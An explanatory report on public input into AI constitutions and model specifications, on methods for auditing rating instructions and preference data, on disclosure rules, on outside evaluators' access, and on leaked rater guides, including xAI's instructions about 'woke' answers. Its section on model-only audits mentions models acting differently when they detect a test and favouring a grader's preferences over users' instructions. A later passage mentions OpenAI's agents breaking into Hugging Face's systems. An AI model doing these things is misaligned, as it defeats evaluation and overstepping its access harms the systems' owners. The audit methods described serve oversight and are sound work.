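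score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose 95% of group A and 70% of group B agree with a statement. Its score is 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.665, so it fails, because the effective cutoff was 0.723. It fails even if group A is twice as large as group B, in which case about 87% of all participants support it. A statement that 86% of each group supports has slightly less support overall, but it passes with a score of 0.74.

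*Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that the process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses that criticism, since the smaller group could block a statement that the larger one loved. But it protects only the two groups that the software found. Suppose 10% of each group have a disability, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement would score 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and pass easily.

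The researchers took the public's highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. They matched the number partly because a constitution of similar length was less likely to cause problems in training. They merged similar statements and turned each one into an instruction that a model could apply to a pair of answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

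They then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two texts shared roughly half their concepts. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on answers that are easy to understand, and it included a preference for answers adapted to people with disabilities. Anthropic's discouraged discrimination but had no specific focus on accessibility. This is some of the best evidence that the people who write a company's constitution can miss something that matters to others.

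The differences in behaviour were mostly small. The models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and maths, and raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On a test for social stereotypes, the model with the public constitution was less biased in all nine categories. The difference in harmlessness barely reached statistical significance, and the paper labels that score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it isn't clear which model did better on it.

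When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On questions about political opinions, however, the public model refused more often, and its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Its rules came from a representative sample, but people can hold strong political views and still want a chatbot to stay out of politics.

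The researchers didn't directly measure how well either model followed its constitution, so the link between particular principles and answers is uncertain. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, although they wrote that this needs much more human input. Anthropic kept Claude's constitution rather than replacing it with the public one. According to its model card for Claude 3, it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

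### OpenAI asks about its Model Spec

OpenAI took a different approach. In early 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned that OpenAI had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wanted much broader public input. That August, *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants did not have to read the specification. Each person saw between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

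OpenAI then had a language model use the specification to rank the same answers. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, agreement by chance would be 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

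The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it looks. OpenAI had earlier trained its ranking model on data about human preferences, and acknowledges that this probably affected how the model interpreted the specification. When a rule was vague, the model might have agreed with the participants because it relied on what people usually like. The participants might also have liked the answers but disliked the rule behind them.

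OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the rankings, proposed changes to the specification, and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. For example, the researcher noticed that participants would value a model that recognised indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the automatic method missed this. The second method would not work for a million people, because a researcher could not read all their explanations.

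OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. A vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), lists a change on political content among those adopted. It names tailored political content and erotica as the two areas where OpenAI didn't adopt what participants wanted.

The same participants had also rated criteria for a good answer, from −10 for something the answer should avoid to +10, and could write their own. OpenAI published these criteria in January 2026 in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). After the researchers removed unusable entries, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts. They released a full set, which includes conflicting criteria, and a core set, which usually has four compatible criteria per prompt.

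The full set of criteria contains disagreements that a single guide has to leave out. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, two conflicting criteria both had positive average ratings. One was that the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and the other was that it should include Islamic context. The core set left out both. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core set often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

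The full set gives unusual opinions more influence. To score an answer, the researchers add up the weights of the criteria it meets and divide by the highest achievable score. Each weight depends on the average rating and the number of people who gave one:

weight = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2, or 10. Participants also wrote their own criteria, which nobody else rated, so a criterion that its writer rated 10 would also have a weight of 10. One enthusiast can therefore count as much as 16 people with moderate views, which may help the company notice a concern it hadn't thought of but would be strange in a vote.

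In a follow-up with 982 people and 140 of the prompts, both sets of criteria correctly predicted a person's preference between two new answers a little over 60% of the time. They matched the crowd's average order for about 75% of pairs. Rules drawn from a group evidently describe the group much better than they describe any one member. Hitzig and colleagues present the criteria as a tool for studying disagreement and diagnosing models, and note that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

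### Who gets asked, and what

These samples are much broader than the 40 contractors and handful of researchers behind InstructGPT, but both left people out. Huang and colleagues balanced theirs by age, gender, income and region, but couldn't balance it by race because they depended on the survey company's demographic tools. They also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier trial that included them had produced poor data. That's understandable, but a tenant who has never heard of a chatbot may still depend on one if her landlord uses it to answer complaints. OpenAI's participants all had to read English.

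In June 2025, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, asked users of X, his social network, to reply to a post with "divisive facts" for training Grok, xAI's chatbot. He meant things that were politically incorrect but true. This was an open call with no sampling, so the replies came from people who used X, happened to see the post and were willing to answer in public. More replies wouldn't have made the group more representative, because the same kinds of people would probably have been missing.

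The wording of Musk's request also limited what people could contribute. A user who thought Grok was already too divisive couldn't say so by supplying a divisive fact. The post also didn't explain who would check whether the facts were true or choose between them. Through the request, xAI collected training material but learned very little about how the public wanted Grok to behave.

More careful surveys have a milder version of the same problem. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a paper by Meta researchers, surveyed about 15,000 people, with representative samples from five countries, and found that their preferences varied more than the answers of 21 language models. If someone wants a blunt answer and all the answers on offer are gentle, the survey records which gentle answer they disliked least. The researchers recommended generating deliberately varied answers and released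 a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons, which developers, including Meta, can choose whether to use.

OpenAI had tried to avoid this by having a model generate several opinions about the best answer and then write an answer for each. The range of answers still depended on which opinions the model produced. Participants could suggest something different in their own criteria, but nobody else voted on those.

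Anthropic's exercise gave people more freedom because they could write statements for others to vote on. Huang and colleagues doubt that their 21 opening statements made much difference among 275, and they are probably right. The moderation may have mattered more. For instance, the researchers removed a demand that the AI report illegal activity, because changing a constitution can't give a model the ability to do that. This makes sense as a technical decision, but the participant had said what the product should do, and the process had no way to pass that on to anyone who could build it.

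Another project asked people about their values instead of which answers they preferred. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes a trial with 500 people, sampled to represent the US population, on divisive subjects such as how a chatbot should respond to a request for abortion advice. The organisers tried to find the moral intuitions that participants considered wisest and arrange them in a "moral graph". They report that this helped bridge disagreements. OpenAI funded the work, and the organisers evaluated their own method. They also chose the subjects, which limited the disagreements the process could bridge.

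### Who can refuse, and who answers for harm

In all of these projects, only the developer could refuse the result. The Americans who wrote Anthropic's public constitution voted on separate statements, but not on the merged document or the model trained on it. OpenAI didn't take its final proposals back to participants, which it lists as a limitation of the study. It also says that it is less likely to accept changes to its higher-level rules, so the public had the least influence on the rules that developers and users can't override.

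LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update*, a summary by a news aggregator, concludes that companies can more readily adopt public input that fits their existing values. That is surely true, but it means a company may mostly use the answers that already agree with it. A survey is most informative where people disagree with the company, but the company also has the most reason to reject those answers.

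OpenAI's reasons for refusing carry some weight, and it would be careless for a company to adopt every popular proposal from such a survey. Someone who judges a single political leaflet, written for a worried pensioner in Ohio, may see nothing wrong with it, because they can't see that ChatGPT could write a different one for every voter in the state. OpenAI's reviewers considered the risk of mass manipulation, along with the company's safety policy and whether the model could tell what a user intended. Participants also judged sexual content without having to weigh the safety of children or users' emotional reliance on the model.

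In Coyne's terms, these exercises therefore collected evidence about public preferences but gave the public no authority. Such evidence can change the rules, as Anthropic's principle on disability shows. But words like "constitution" and talk of democratic input suggest a stronger public role. If a company later defended an unpopular rule by saying that the public had written it, Coyne's charge of laundering responsibility would fit. OpenAI has been fairly careful here, since it describes the internal review, calls the work an early experiment, and accepts that a heavily automated process may not be legitimate enough.

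A company could give participants some authority without adopting every idea. It could announce a threshold of support in advance and promise either to adopt each proposal that passed or to publish its reason for refusing. The same participants could then vote on whether the reason was good enough, perhaps after hearing from experts on child safety or elections. On some questions, such as whether the assistant should discuss an election, the company could agree to accept the result of that second vote. This process would be slower and would produce some bad decisions, but the public would know which decisions it had the power to make.

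Participants still couldn't answer for harm in any practical sense. Suppose they vote for an assistant that always presents both sides, and a cancer patient asks whether ginger can replace chemotherapy. The assistant gives each side equal space, and the patient stops treatment. The people who voted for balance never saw the question and had no chance to test the model. The company chose how to turn their vote into an instruction, decided the model was ready and offered it to the patient.

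A developer that lets the public vote on its rating instructions is still responsible for how the model behaves. Coyne is right that giving authority to raters or the public can make responsibility harder to assign. A developer can avoid this by committing, before it collects any votes, to answer for whatever the model does as a result. It owes the same commitment to raters, who have even less control over the instructions than voters do.

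## How instructions and the ratings they produce are audited

A developer's promise to take responsibility for its model is hard to enforce if nobody else can check how the model came to behave as it does. Auditors with access to the rating instructions can look for faults in them, and those with the ratings can estimate which criteria raters applied, whether or not they match the instructions. Most outsiders have only the finished model, so they can do little more than compare its answers with what the developer has published.

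### With the document

Conflicts between rules are easy to miss because each rule makes sense alone. To find them, an auditor can take the rules two at a time and write a prompt for each pair that brings them into conflict. DeepMind's 23 rules for Sparrow make 253 pairs, which is tedious but manageable. Under OpenAI's Lily guides, ChatGPT should be both warm and more restrained, so the auditor might write a message from someone whose dog has just died, along with a tender reply and a reserved one. If several people who know the guide choose different replies and cite different passages, the guide needs a ruling on which passage takes priority.

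An auditor looking for cases the guide misses needs prompts that its writers didn't invent, since the writers would probably overlook the same cases again. If the guide doesn't settle 30 of 200 real requests drawn at random, it fails to cover about 15% of requests, give or take five percentage points. This check would still miss some omissions. For example, the guidelines for OpenAI's 2024 safety ratings didn't tell raters how often to include a refusal of a harmless request, and testing the guidelines on one request at a time couldn't reveal that.

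To check for slanted examples, an auditor can swap the party, religion or country in a sample answer and see whether the rules still support the verdict. The auditor can also count how many examples favour each side. If seven of a guide's eight examples of political bias favour the same party, raters may become quicker to notice bias in that direction than in the other, although no rule tells them to. The slant may be unintended, since the guide's writers may have taken the examples from complaints they received.

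To compare two versions of a guide, an auditor can apply both to the same 200 requests and count the verdicts that differ. This is more useful than having software list every changed word, because replacing "should" with "may" could reverse hundreds of verdicts, while a rewritten chapter might reverse none. The auditor also needs the rulings that managers issued between versions, because raters were following those as well.

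### With the ratings

Anthropic published its 2022 comparisons, so anyone can study them. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the human values in the data. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, for the phrase "human value", assigned a value to each paper they selected, and grouped the values into seven categories. Five researchers then coded 6,501 preferences from Anthropic's data by hand. Before that, all five coded the same 200 preferences, and their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, which suggests they understood the categories in much the same way.

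| Value | Preferences | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Information seeking, for immediate use | 2,403 | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 1,999 | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | 619 | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | 495 | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 396 | 6.09% |
| Well-being and peace | 386 | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 203 | 3.12% |

Next, they trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the hand-coded examples and used it to label the whole dataset and two others. People checked 500 of its labels and found 84% correct. It was worst at recognising empathy and well-being, for which it had fewer training examples than for most other values.

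These figures probably reflect what people talked about more than what raters rewarded. The coders labeled the user's question together with the answer, and both answers in a comparison reply to the same conversation. In the full dataset, wisdom and knowledge accounted for 33.84% of the chosen answers and 33.71% of the rejected ones. Justice accounted for 1.76% of each. Because the shares are so similar, they are almost no help in explaining why raters chose one answer over another.

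The labels don't measure quality either. One user asked which branch of the military has the most personnel, and the assistant replied that it was the United States military. The coders labeled this "wisdom and knowledge", although the reply didn't answer the question.

The method is more useful for finding gaps in coverage. If only 3% of the conversations concern rights, the reward model has few chances to learn what makes a good answer about rights. Obi and colleagues worry about this most for models that people might use in medicine or law enforcement.

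Reading the data by hand also revealed bad answers among the chosen ones. When a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, the chosen answer proposed calling women "Wombo". Obi and colleagues present this as an unethical answer that someone selected as suitable. But the rejected answer may have been worse, so an auditor should read both before blaming the rater.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the choice between the two answers. They reverse constitutional AI by using comparisons to recover written principles. Their method has five steps:

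1. A language model reads each pair of answers with the rater's choice and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and reports which answer the principle favours, or that it isn't relevant.
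5. The researchers discard principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or that don't help to predict the choices. They rank the others by the number of choices each predicts correctly minus the number it gets wrong.

Suppose the instructions put accuracy first, and an auditor tests two principles on ten comparisons. One principle is to choose the more accurate answer, and the other is to choose the longer answer. A dash means the two answers are equally accurate.

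| Comparison | Rater chose | More accurate | Longer |
|---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | – | A |
| 4 | A | – | A |
| 5 | B | A | B |
| 6 | B | B | A |
| 7 | A | – | A |
| 8 | B | – | B |
| 9 | A | A | B |
| 10 | B | – | B |

The accuracy principle predicts four choices correctly and one incorrectly, so its score is 3. The length principle predicts eight correctly and two incorrectly, so its score is 6. An auditor who looked only at these scores might report that the raters had ignored their instructions and rewarded length.

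But the principles favour different answers in only three comparisons (5, 6 and 9), and in two of those the rater chose the more accurate answer. Length scores higher because it applies to all ten pairs, while accuracy applies to five. Applying accuracy first and using length only to break ties reproduces nine of the ten choices, compared with eight for length alone. The raters may well have been following the instructions, but three conflicts are too few to be sure, so the auditor should look for more pairs in which the shorter answer is more accurate.

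Findeis and colleagues tested whether their method could recover an unusual preference. They took comparisons from the AlpacaEval dataset and reversed every choice, so that people seemed to prefer the worse answer. They then extracted principles from 65 reversed pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices with the principles and 27% when it picked the answer it considered best. With 324 pairs for each stage, the figures were 61% and 34%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so a poor match can mean that the model applying the principles can't follow them, even if they are right.

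They also looked for biases in about 13,000 comparisons from three public datasets. A principle favouring "overly lengthy" answers predicted 57.1% of the choices it applied to in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers, and 57.7% in PRISM, which has ratings from 1,396 people with varied backgrounds. Both figures are only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. A principle favouring numbered lists predicted more of the choices, 73% in AlpacaEval and 72% in PRISM, but applied to fewer pairs. A language model decided which answers were overly long, and the raters may have thought those answers were thorough.

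Findeis and colleagues stress that their method finds correlations and can't prove why anyone chose an answer. Different sets of principles can fit the same ratings equally well, so the raters in the invented example might have been rewarding detail rather than length. The researchers also warn that someone could pick whichever explanation confirmed a prejudice about a demographic group.

An auditor can also compare datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scores a trait above zero if raters tended to favour it and below zero if they tended to reject it. Wordiness scored 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in general arena-style voting data. Politeness scored 0.14, 0.15 and 0.01, in the same order. MultiPref's raters often disagreed over length, but as a group they clearly favoured longer answers. The arena voters' indifference to politeness could come from who they were, what they asked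 or how the site worded the question, and an auditor can't tell which from the scores alone.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtract one answer's list from the other's, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small neural network describes each difference using only a few features from a larger set. The method finds these features without a language model first guessing at principles. A language model then puts the features into words, and a statistical model estimates how much each one affects an answer's chance of winning.

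The audit separates what raters prefer from what the data could reveal. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, no analysis can tell whether raters care about politeness. In seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of what an ordinary reward model could predict. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers and PRISM's raters disliked them. Chatbot Arena's voters tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples and trained on the result, safety improved by 37% with no loss in general performance. This makes the audit more convincing, because correcting a preference it had identified changed the model.

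### With only the model

Outsiders without the instructions or the ratings can still test a model against its developer's published specification. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues extracted more than 100 statements about behaviour from developers' documents, generated prompts to test each one, and had language models judge the answers. They tested 16 models from six developers and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

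One audit used each developer's own models as judges, reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when the developer's own grader judges it. This prevents the developer from blaming a rival's judge. But model graders tend to favour their own answers, so the test may miss some violations. A judge can also misread a rule and report a violation where there is none.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for weak points in model specifications. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one value against another, and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' answers differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

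They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. Requests on which the models disagreed were five to 13 times more likely to produce frequent violations. Some of these requests exposed contradictions in the specification, because any answer would break one principle or another. The AI judges also often disagreed about whether an answer complied, which suggests that the wording was ambiguous. An auditor who has only the specification and the model can therefore find faults in both.

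Such tests tell auditors less about what happens in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that, in Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, models' awareness of evaluation affected their behaviour.

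Even an accurate test of a model's answers doesn't show an outside auditor why they depart from the specification. Suppose the specification calls for direct answers when the evidence is clear, and the auditor finds that the assistant hedges on 30 of 100 such questions. The people who wrote the rating instructions may have turned "answer directly" into "show humility", or they may have written a good rule that hurried raters ignored. The raters may have followed the rule, but the reward model learned to score cautious phrases highly for some other reason. The developer may also have recently added a line to the system prompt, or published a specification that the model's training didn't yet reflect.

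With more access, the auditor could narrow this down. They would first ask people to rate a direct answer and a hedging one using the instructions. If the direct answer clearly rates higher, the auditor would check whether raters chose such answers in training. If they did, the auditor would then check how the reward model scores each answer. If the direct answer scores higher there too, the cause probably lies later, in reinforcement learning or the system prompt. The later stages are worth checking because Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders.

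A good result may not be due to the rating instructions. An assistant might answer directly because its raters followed the instructions well, or because it already tended to answer directly before anyone rated its responses.

### What developers have to disclose

No disclosure rule in Europe or the United States clearly requires a chatbot developer to publish its rating instructions. The EU AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator access to them. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise for, and how the provider obtained and selected its data.

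Annex XI doesn't mention rating instructions, and a provider might describe its methods in a few paragraphs, although a regulator could reasonably argue that the instructions define what a chatbot is optimised for. The omission is noticeable because the Act's separate list for high-risk systems does mention "labelling procedures". For models that pose a systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a description of alignment and fine-tuning, and the EU's voluntary code of practice asks signatories to give the AI Office a specification of how the model should behave. That covers the principles, but not necessarily the guide that raters use to apply them.

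The public gets much less under the Act, mainly a summary of the content used for training. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand further information and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. An expert could therefore read rating instructions if the Commission asked for them, but confidentiality rules would limit what outsiders could learn.

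In the US, President Trump's 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The models should seek the truth, and developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into them unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. Rating instructions are an obvious place to look for such judgements, since a sample answer can favour one side even if no rule does.

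The order lets vendors show compliance with a system prompt, specification, evaluations or other relevant documentation, and tells officials to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. A vendor could submit its rating instructions, but it could also comply by submitting other documents instead. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 sets a basic level of disclosure that includes model cards and acceptable use policies. Vendors give these materials to the agency buying the model, and there is no general duty to make them public. A model could therefore pass because its specification is neutral, even if its raters work from slanted examples.

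The most direct check is in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers first published in 2023. One of its original 100 indicators is whether a developer discloses the instructions it gives to the people who create or label its data. A developer earns a point for publishing them, and the only penalty for keeping them secret is losing that point. As Dias notes, the index has also found that companies usually don't disclose which data-work firms they use, so outsiders may not know whom to ask for the instructions.

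Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, wrote a *Transparency Template* for reporting on data work. It asks development teams whether they give workers instructions, how they will test those instructions, and whether the instructions include examples of correct and incorrect work. Teams should also compare their instructions with a checklist and explain any differences. The template also asks whether workers get paid for time spent reading instructions and how they can contest rejected work.

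A company could complete the template without revealing any of its rating rules. The detailed answers go to a central team inside the company, such as one responsible for AI governance. The company's broader report covers policies, including how often teams fail to test or provide instructions. If companies used the template honestly, it could improve how they write instructions and treat raters, but outsiders still couldn't judge what raters learn to reward. The template is also a draft for comment, and nobody has to use it.

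Newer measures deal mainly with safety. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six companies pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and doesn't specify how the reviews should work. An auditor could consider rating instructions relevant to human intentions, but the company chooses whether to show them.

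### What outside evaluators may publish

An auditor with access to a company may still be unable to publish their findings. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI then endorsed editorial independence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish, and that some contracts barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. Its account of the negotiations relies on two unnamed people, but Reuters saw one of the contracts.

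Both companies disputed part of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the description didn't fit all of its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. However, it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

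Ten days later, Anthropic set out three levels of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

| Level | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More information | Their findings without approval, apart from redactions |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as at level 2 |

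SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the first level. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, is at the third. Six of its staff have Anthropic's hardware and office space, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and they can publicly challenge its redactions without revealing what it removed.

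Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it holds back some safety information because it could help malicious people, and some because it is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Rating instructions could easily count as training information. An evaluator who found a slanted example might then have to report that the guide was slanted without printing the example, and readers would have to trust the evaluator's judgment.

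In a separate METR project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would have shown competitors how to speed up, which would make the risks worse.

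That is a serious argument for withholding research methods, but a weaker one for withholding most rating instructions, since a rule against flattery gives a rival little help. It applies better to detailed safety guidance, which might help someone get around a refusal, though an evaluator could describe those parts in general terms.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the firms' access can include training and evaluation data, source code, technical documentation and talks with staff, depending on the project. The list doesn't mention rating instructions, though they could fall under technical documentation. Transluce's project may come closest to covering them, because it will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after pretraining.

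OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its four-month project. That explanation lets readers judge whether Apollo reported no problem because none exists or because it couldn't check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

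Other critics object to the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

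Evaluators may also hold back in their reports to keep their access. OpenAI redacted non-public information from a report by METR and Redwood Research on the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The two organisations told Reuters that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed and stood by their findings. But they also said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

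More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter that addresses some of these pressures. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, receive no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods and the terms of their access. These conditions would make an audit of rating instructions more credible, but the evaluators would still have to ask for the instructions and the ratings.

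Evaluators would also need to talk to raters, who know which rules they couldn't apply and which ones a supervisor told them to ignore. Most raters work for vendors, so evaluators couldn't reach them by interviewing only the developer's employees. Dias contacted data workers directly and joined the groups where they help one another with tasks, although Appen, one of the vendors, has terms that bar workers from discussing confidential information in outside groups. A developer could have its vendors waive such clauses for interviews with evaluators. Without a waiver, evaluators would hear about the instructions mainly from the people who wrote them, and the public would still depend heavily on leaks.

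## How rating instructions leak and what leaks have shown

Rating instructions are hard to keep secret because so many people need to read them. A vendor may send a guide to thousands of contractors in several countries, and a revised version soon afterwards. The easiest way is to share an online document that anyone with the link can open, since nobody has to keep a list of who may read it.

### How the documents get out

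Scale AI used public Google Docs to run projects for Google, Meta and xAI. In June 2025, Business Insider reporters reviewed 85 of these documents, totaling thousands of pages, TechRepublic reports. Scale had marked some of the files "confidential", and anyone with the link could edit some of them. If the editable files included instructions, a stranger could have changed a rule and raters might have followed it.

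At least seven files were manuals for contractors working on Google's Bard. They described the chatbot's weaknesses, such as its trouble with complex questions, and how contractors should address them. Scale disguised its clients inconsistently and left Google's branding on some files. Meta's files included labeled audio clips and standards for how expressive a chatbot's speech should be. xAI's files covered at least ten projects, including Project Xylophone, which had 700 prompts for improving a chatbot's conversation on a wide range of topics.

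The exposure probably put the contractors at greater risk than the clients. Scale's spreadsheets listed contractors' private Gmail addresses next to labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". Other files described pay disputes and named people whom Scale had banned by mistake.

A Scale spokesperson said the company was investigating and had stopped users from publicly sharing documents from its systems. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta didn't reply. Google and Microsoft were reportedly pulling back from Scale at about the same time, but Meta had just invested $14.3 billion in Scale, which gave Meta's rivals another reason to leave. OpenAI had been winding down its work with Scale for months.

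Workers are the other main source of leaks. For his report on Project Lily, Cox saw OpenAI's instruction guides, Slack channels, rating system and some real prompts, and spoke to someone who works with the prompts. He invited other reviewers to contact him through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, from a non-work device. He quoted none of the prompts because that could have exposed his sources.

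A worker can tell a reporter things that a publicly accessible file doesn't show, such as whether anyone follows a rule. But workers choose what to pass on, and someone who is angry about one page of a guide may send only that page. Protecting the source makes such omissions harder to check, because publishing the whole document may reveal who had access to it.

Hackers could also obtain rating instructions by breaking into a vendor's systems. Vendors often work for competing developers, so one break-in could expose several developers' instructions. But no published evidence clearly shows that hackers have obtained a chatbot developer's rating instructions.

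### xAI's instructions on "woke" answers

In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok’s war on woke* described the document that xAI gave its new raters, whom it calls tutors. The reporters had seen internal documents and spoken to seven current and former employees. Five workers said tutors had to review the document when they joined, and current employees said xAI was still using it early that year.

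xAI listed ten principles for rating Grok's answers. Some could appear in any company's guide, such as "be unbiased". Under others, Grok shouldn't "moralize, preach, or judge", accept popular narratives uncritically, or impersonate Elon Musk unless a user asked it to. xAI called wokeness "a breeding ground for bias" and told tutors to look out for it. Unless a user raised them, Grok was supposed to avoid political and climate activism, as well as racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism, which xAI grouped together as "social phobias".

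The sample answers show more clearly what xAI wanted. xAI praised some as "a shining example of what Grok should be" and marked others as violations of its principles. In one violation, Grok said that it is possible to be racist against white people, then added that racism is often systemic and may affect marginalised groups differently. xAI objected that the word "however" undermined what should have been "a hard yes".

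In another example of a violation, a user asked what the US government was doing about the border crisis. Grok listed five kinds of measure and called the situation complex. This time xAI objected that the answer implied the government was doing enough, because it left out the government's critics.

Grok therefore lost marks once for adding context and once for leaving it out. There are reasonable arguments for each verdict, but a tutor would struggle to derive a general rule about context from the two. The tutor could more easily notice that both corrections pleased the political right. A tutor could also learn to mark down the word "however", just as raters on Google's Mint project could have learned to mark down a phrase without considering whether the answer was preachy.

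Other samples fit that pattern less well. xAI praised an answer that called the "one-drop rule", by which any known African ancestor made a person Black, an outdated idea that people had used to justify discrimination. When asked whether misgendering people or a nuclear war would do more harm, Grok was supposed to say that misgendering can be hurtful but that the scale of harm is very different, which few people of any politics would object to.

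Four workers felt that xAI's methods heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one of them called the result "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". Another worker, who had worked in the industry before, thought the work was very normal. xAI also had a project on "political neutrality", in which workers challenged Grok on subjects such as feminism and socialism and taught it to be more open to unproven ideas that people might dismiss as conspiracy theories.

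xAI didn't respond to Business Insider, and there is no report that it changed the document afterwards. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 of its data annotators, according to Business Recorder's *Musk’s xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025). It was cutting its team of generalist tutors, and nothing connects the layoffs to the leak.

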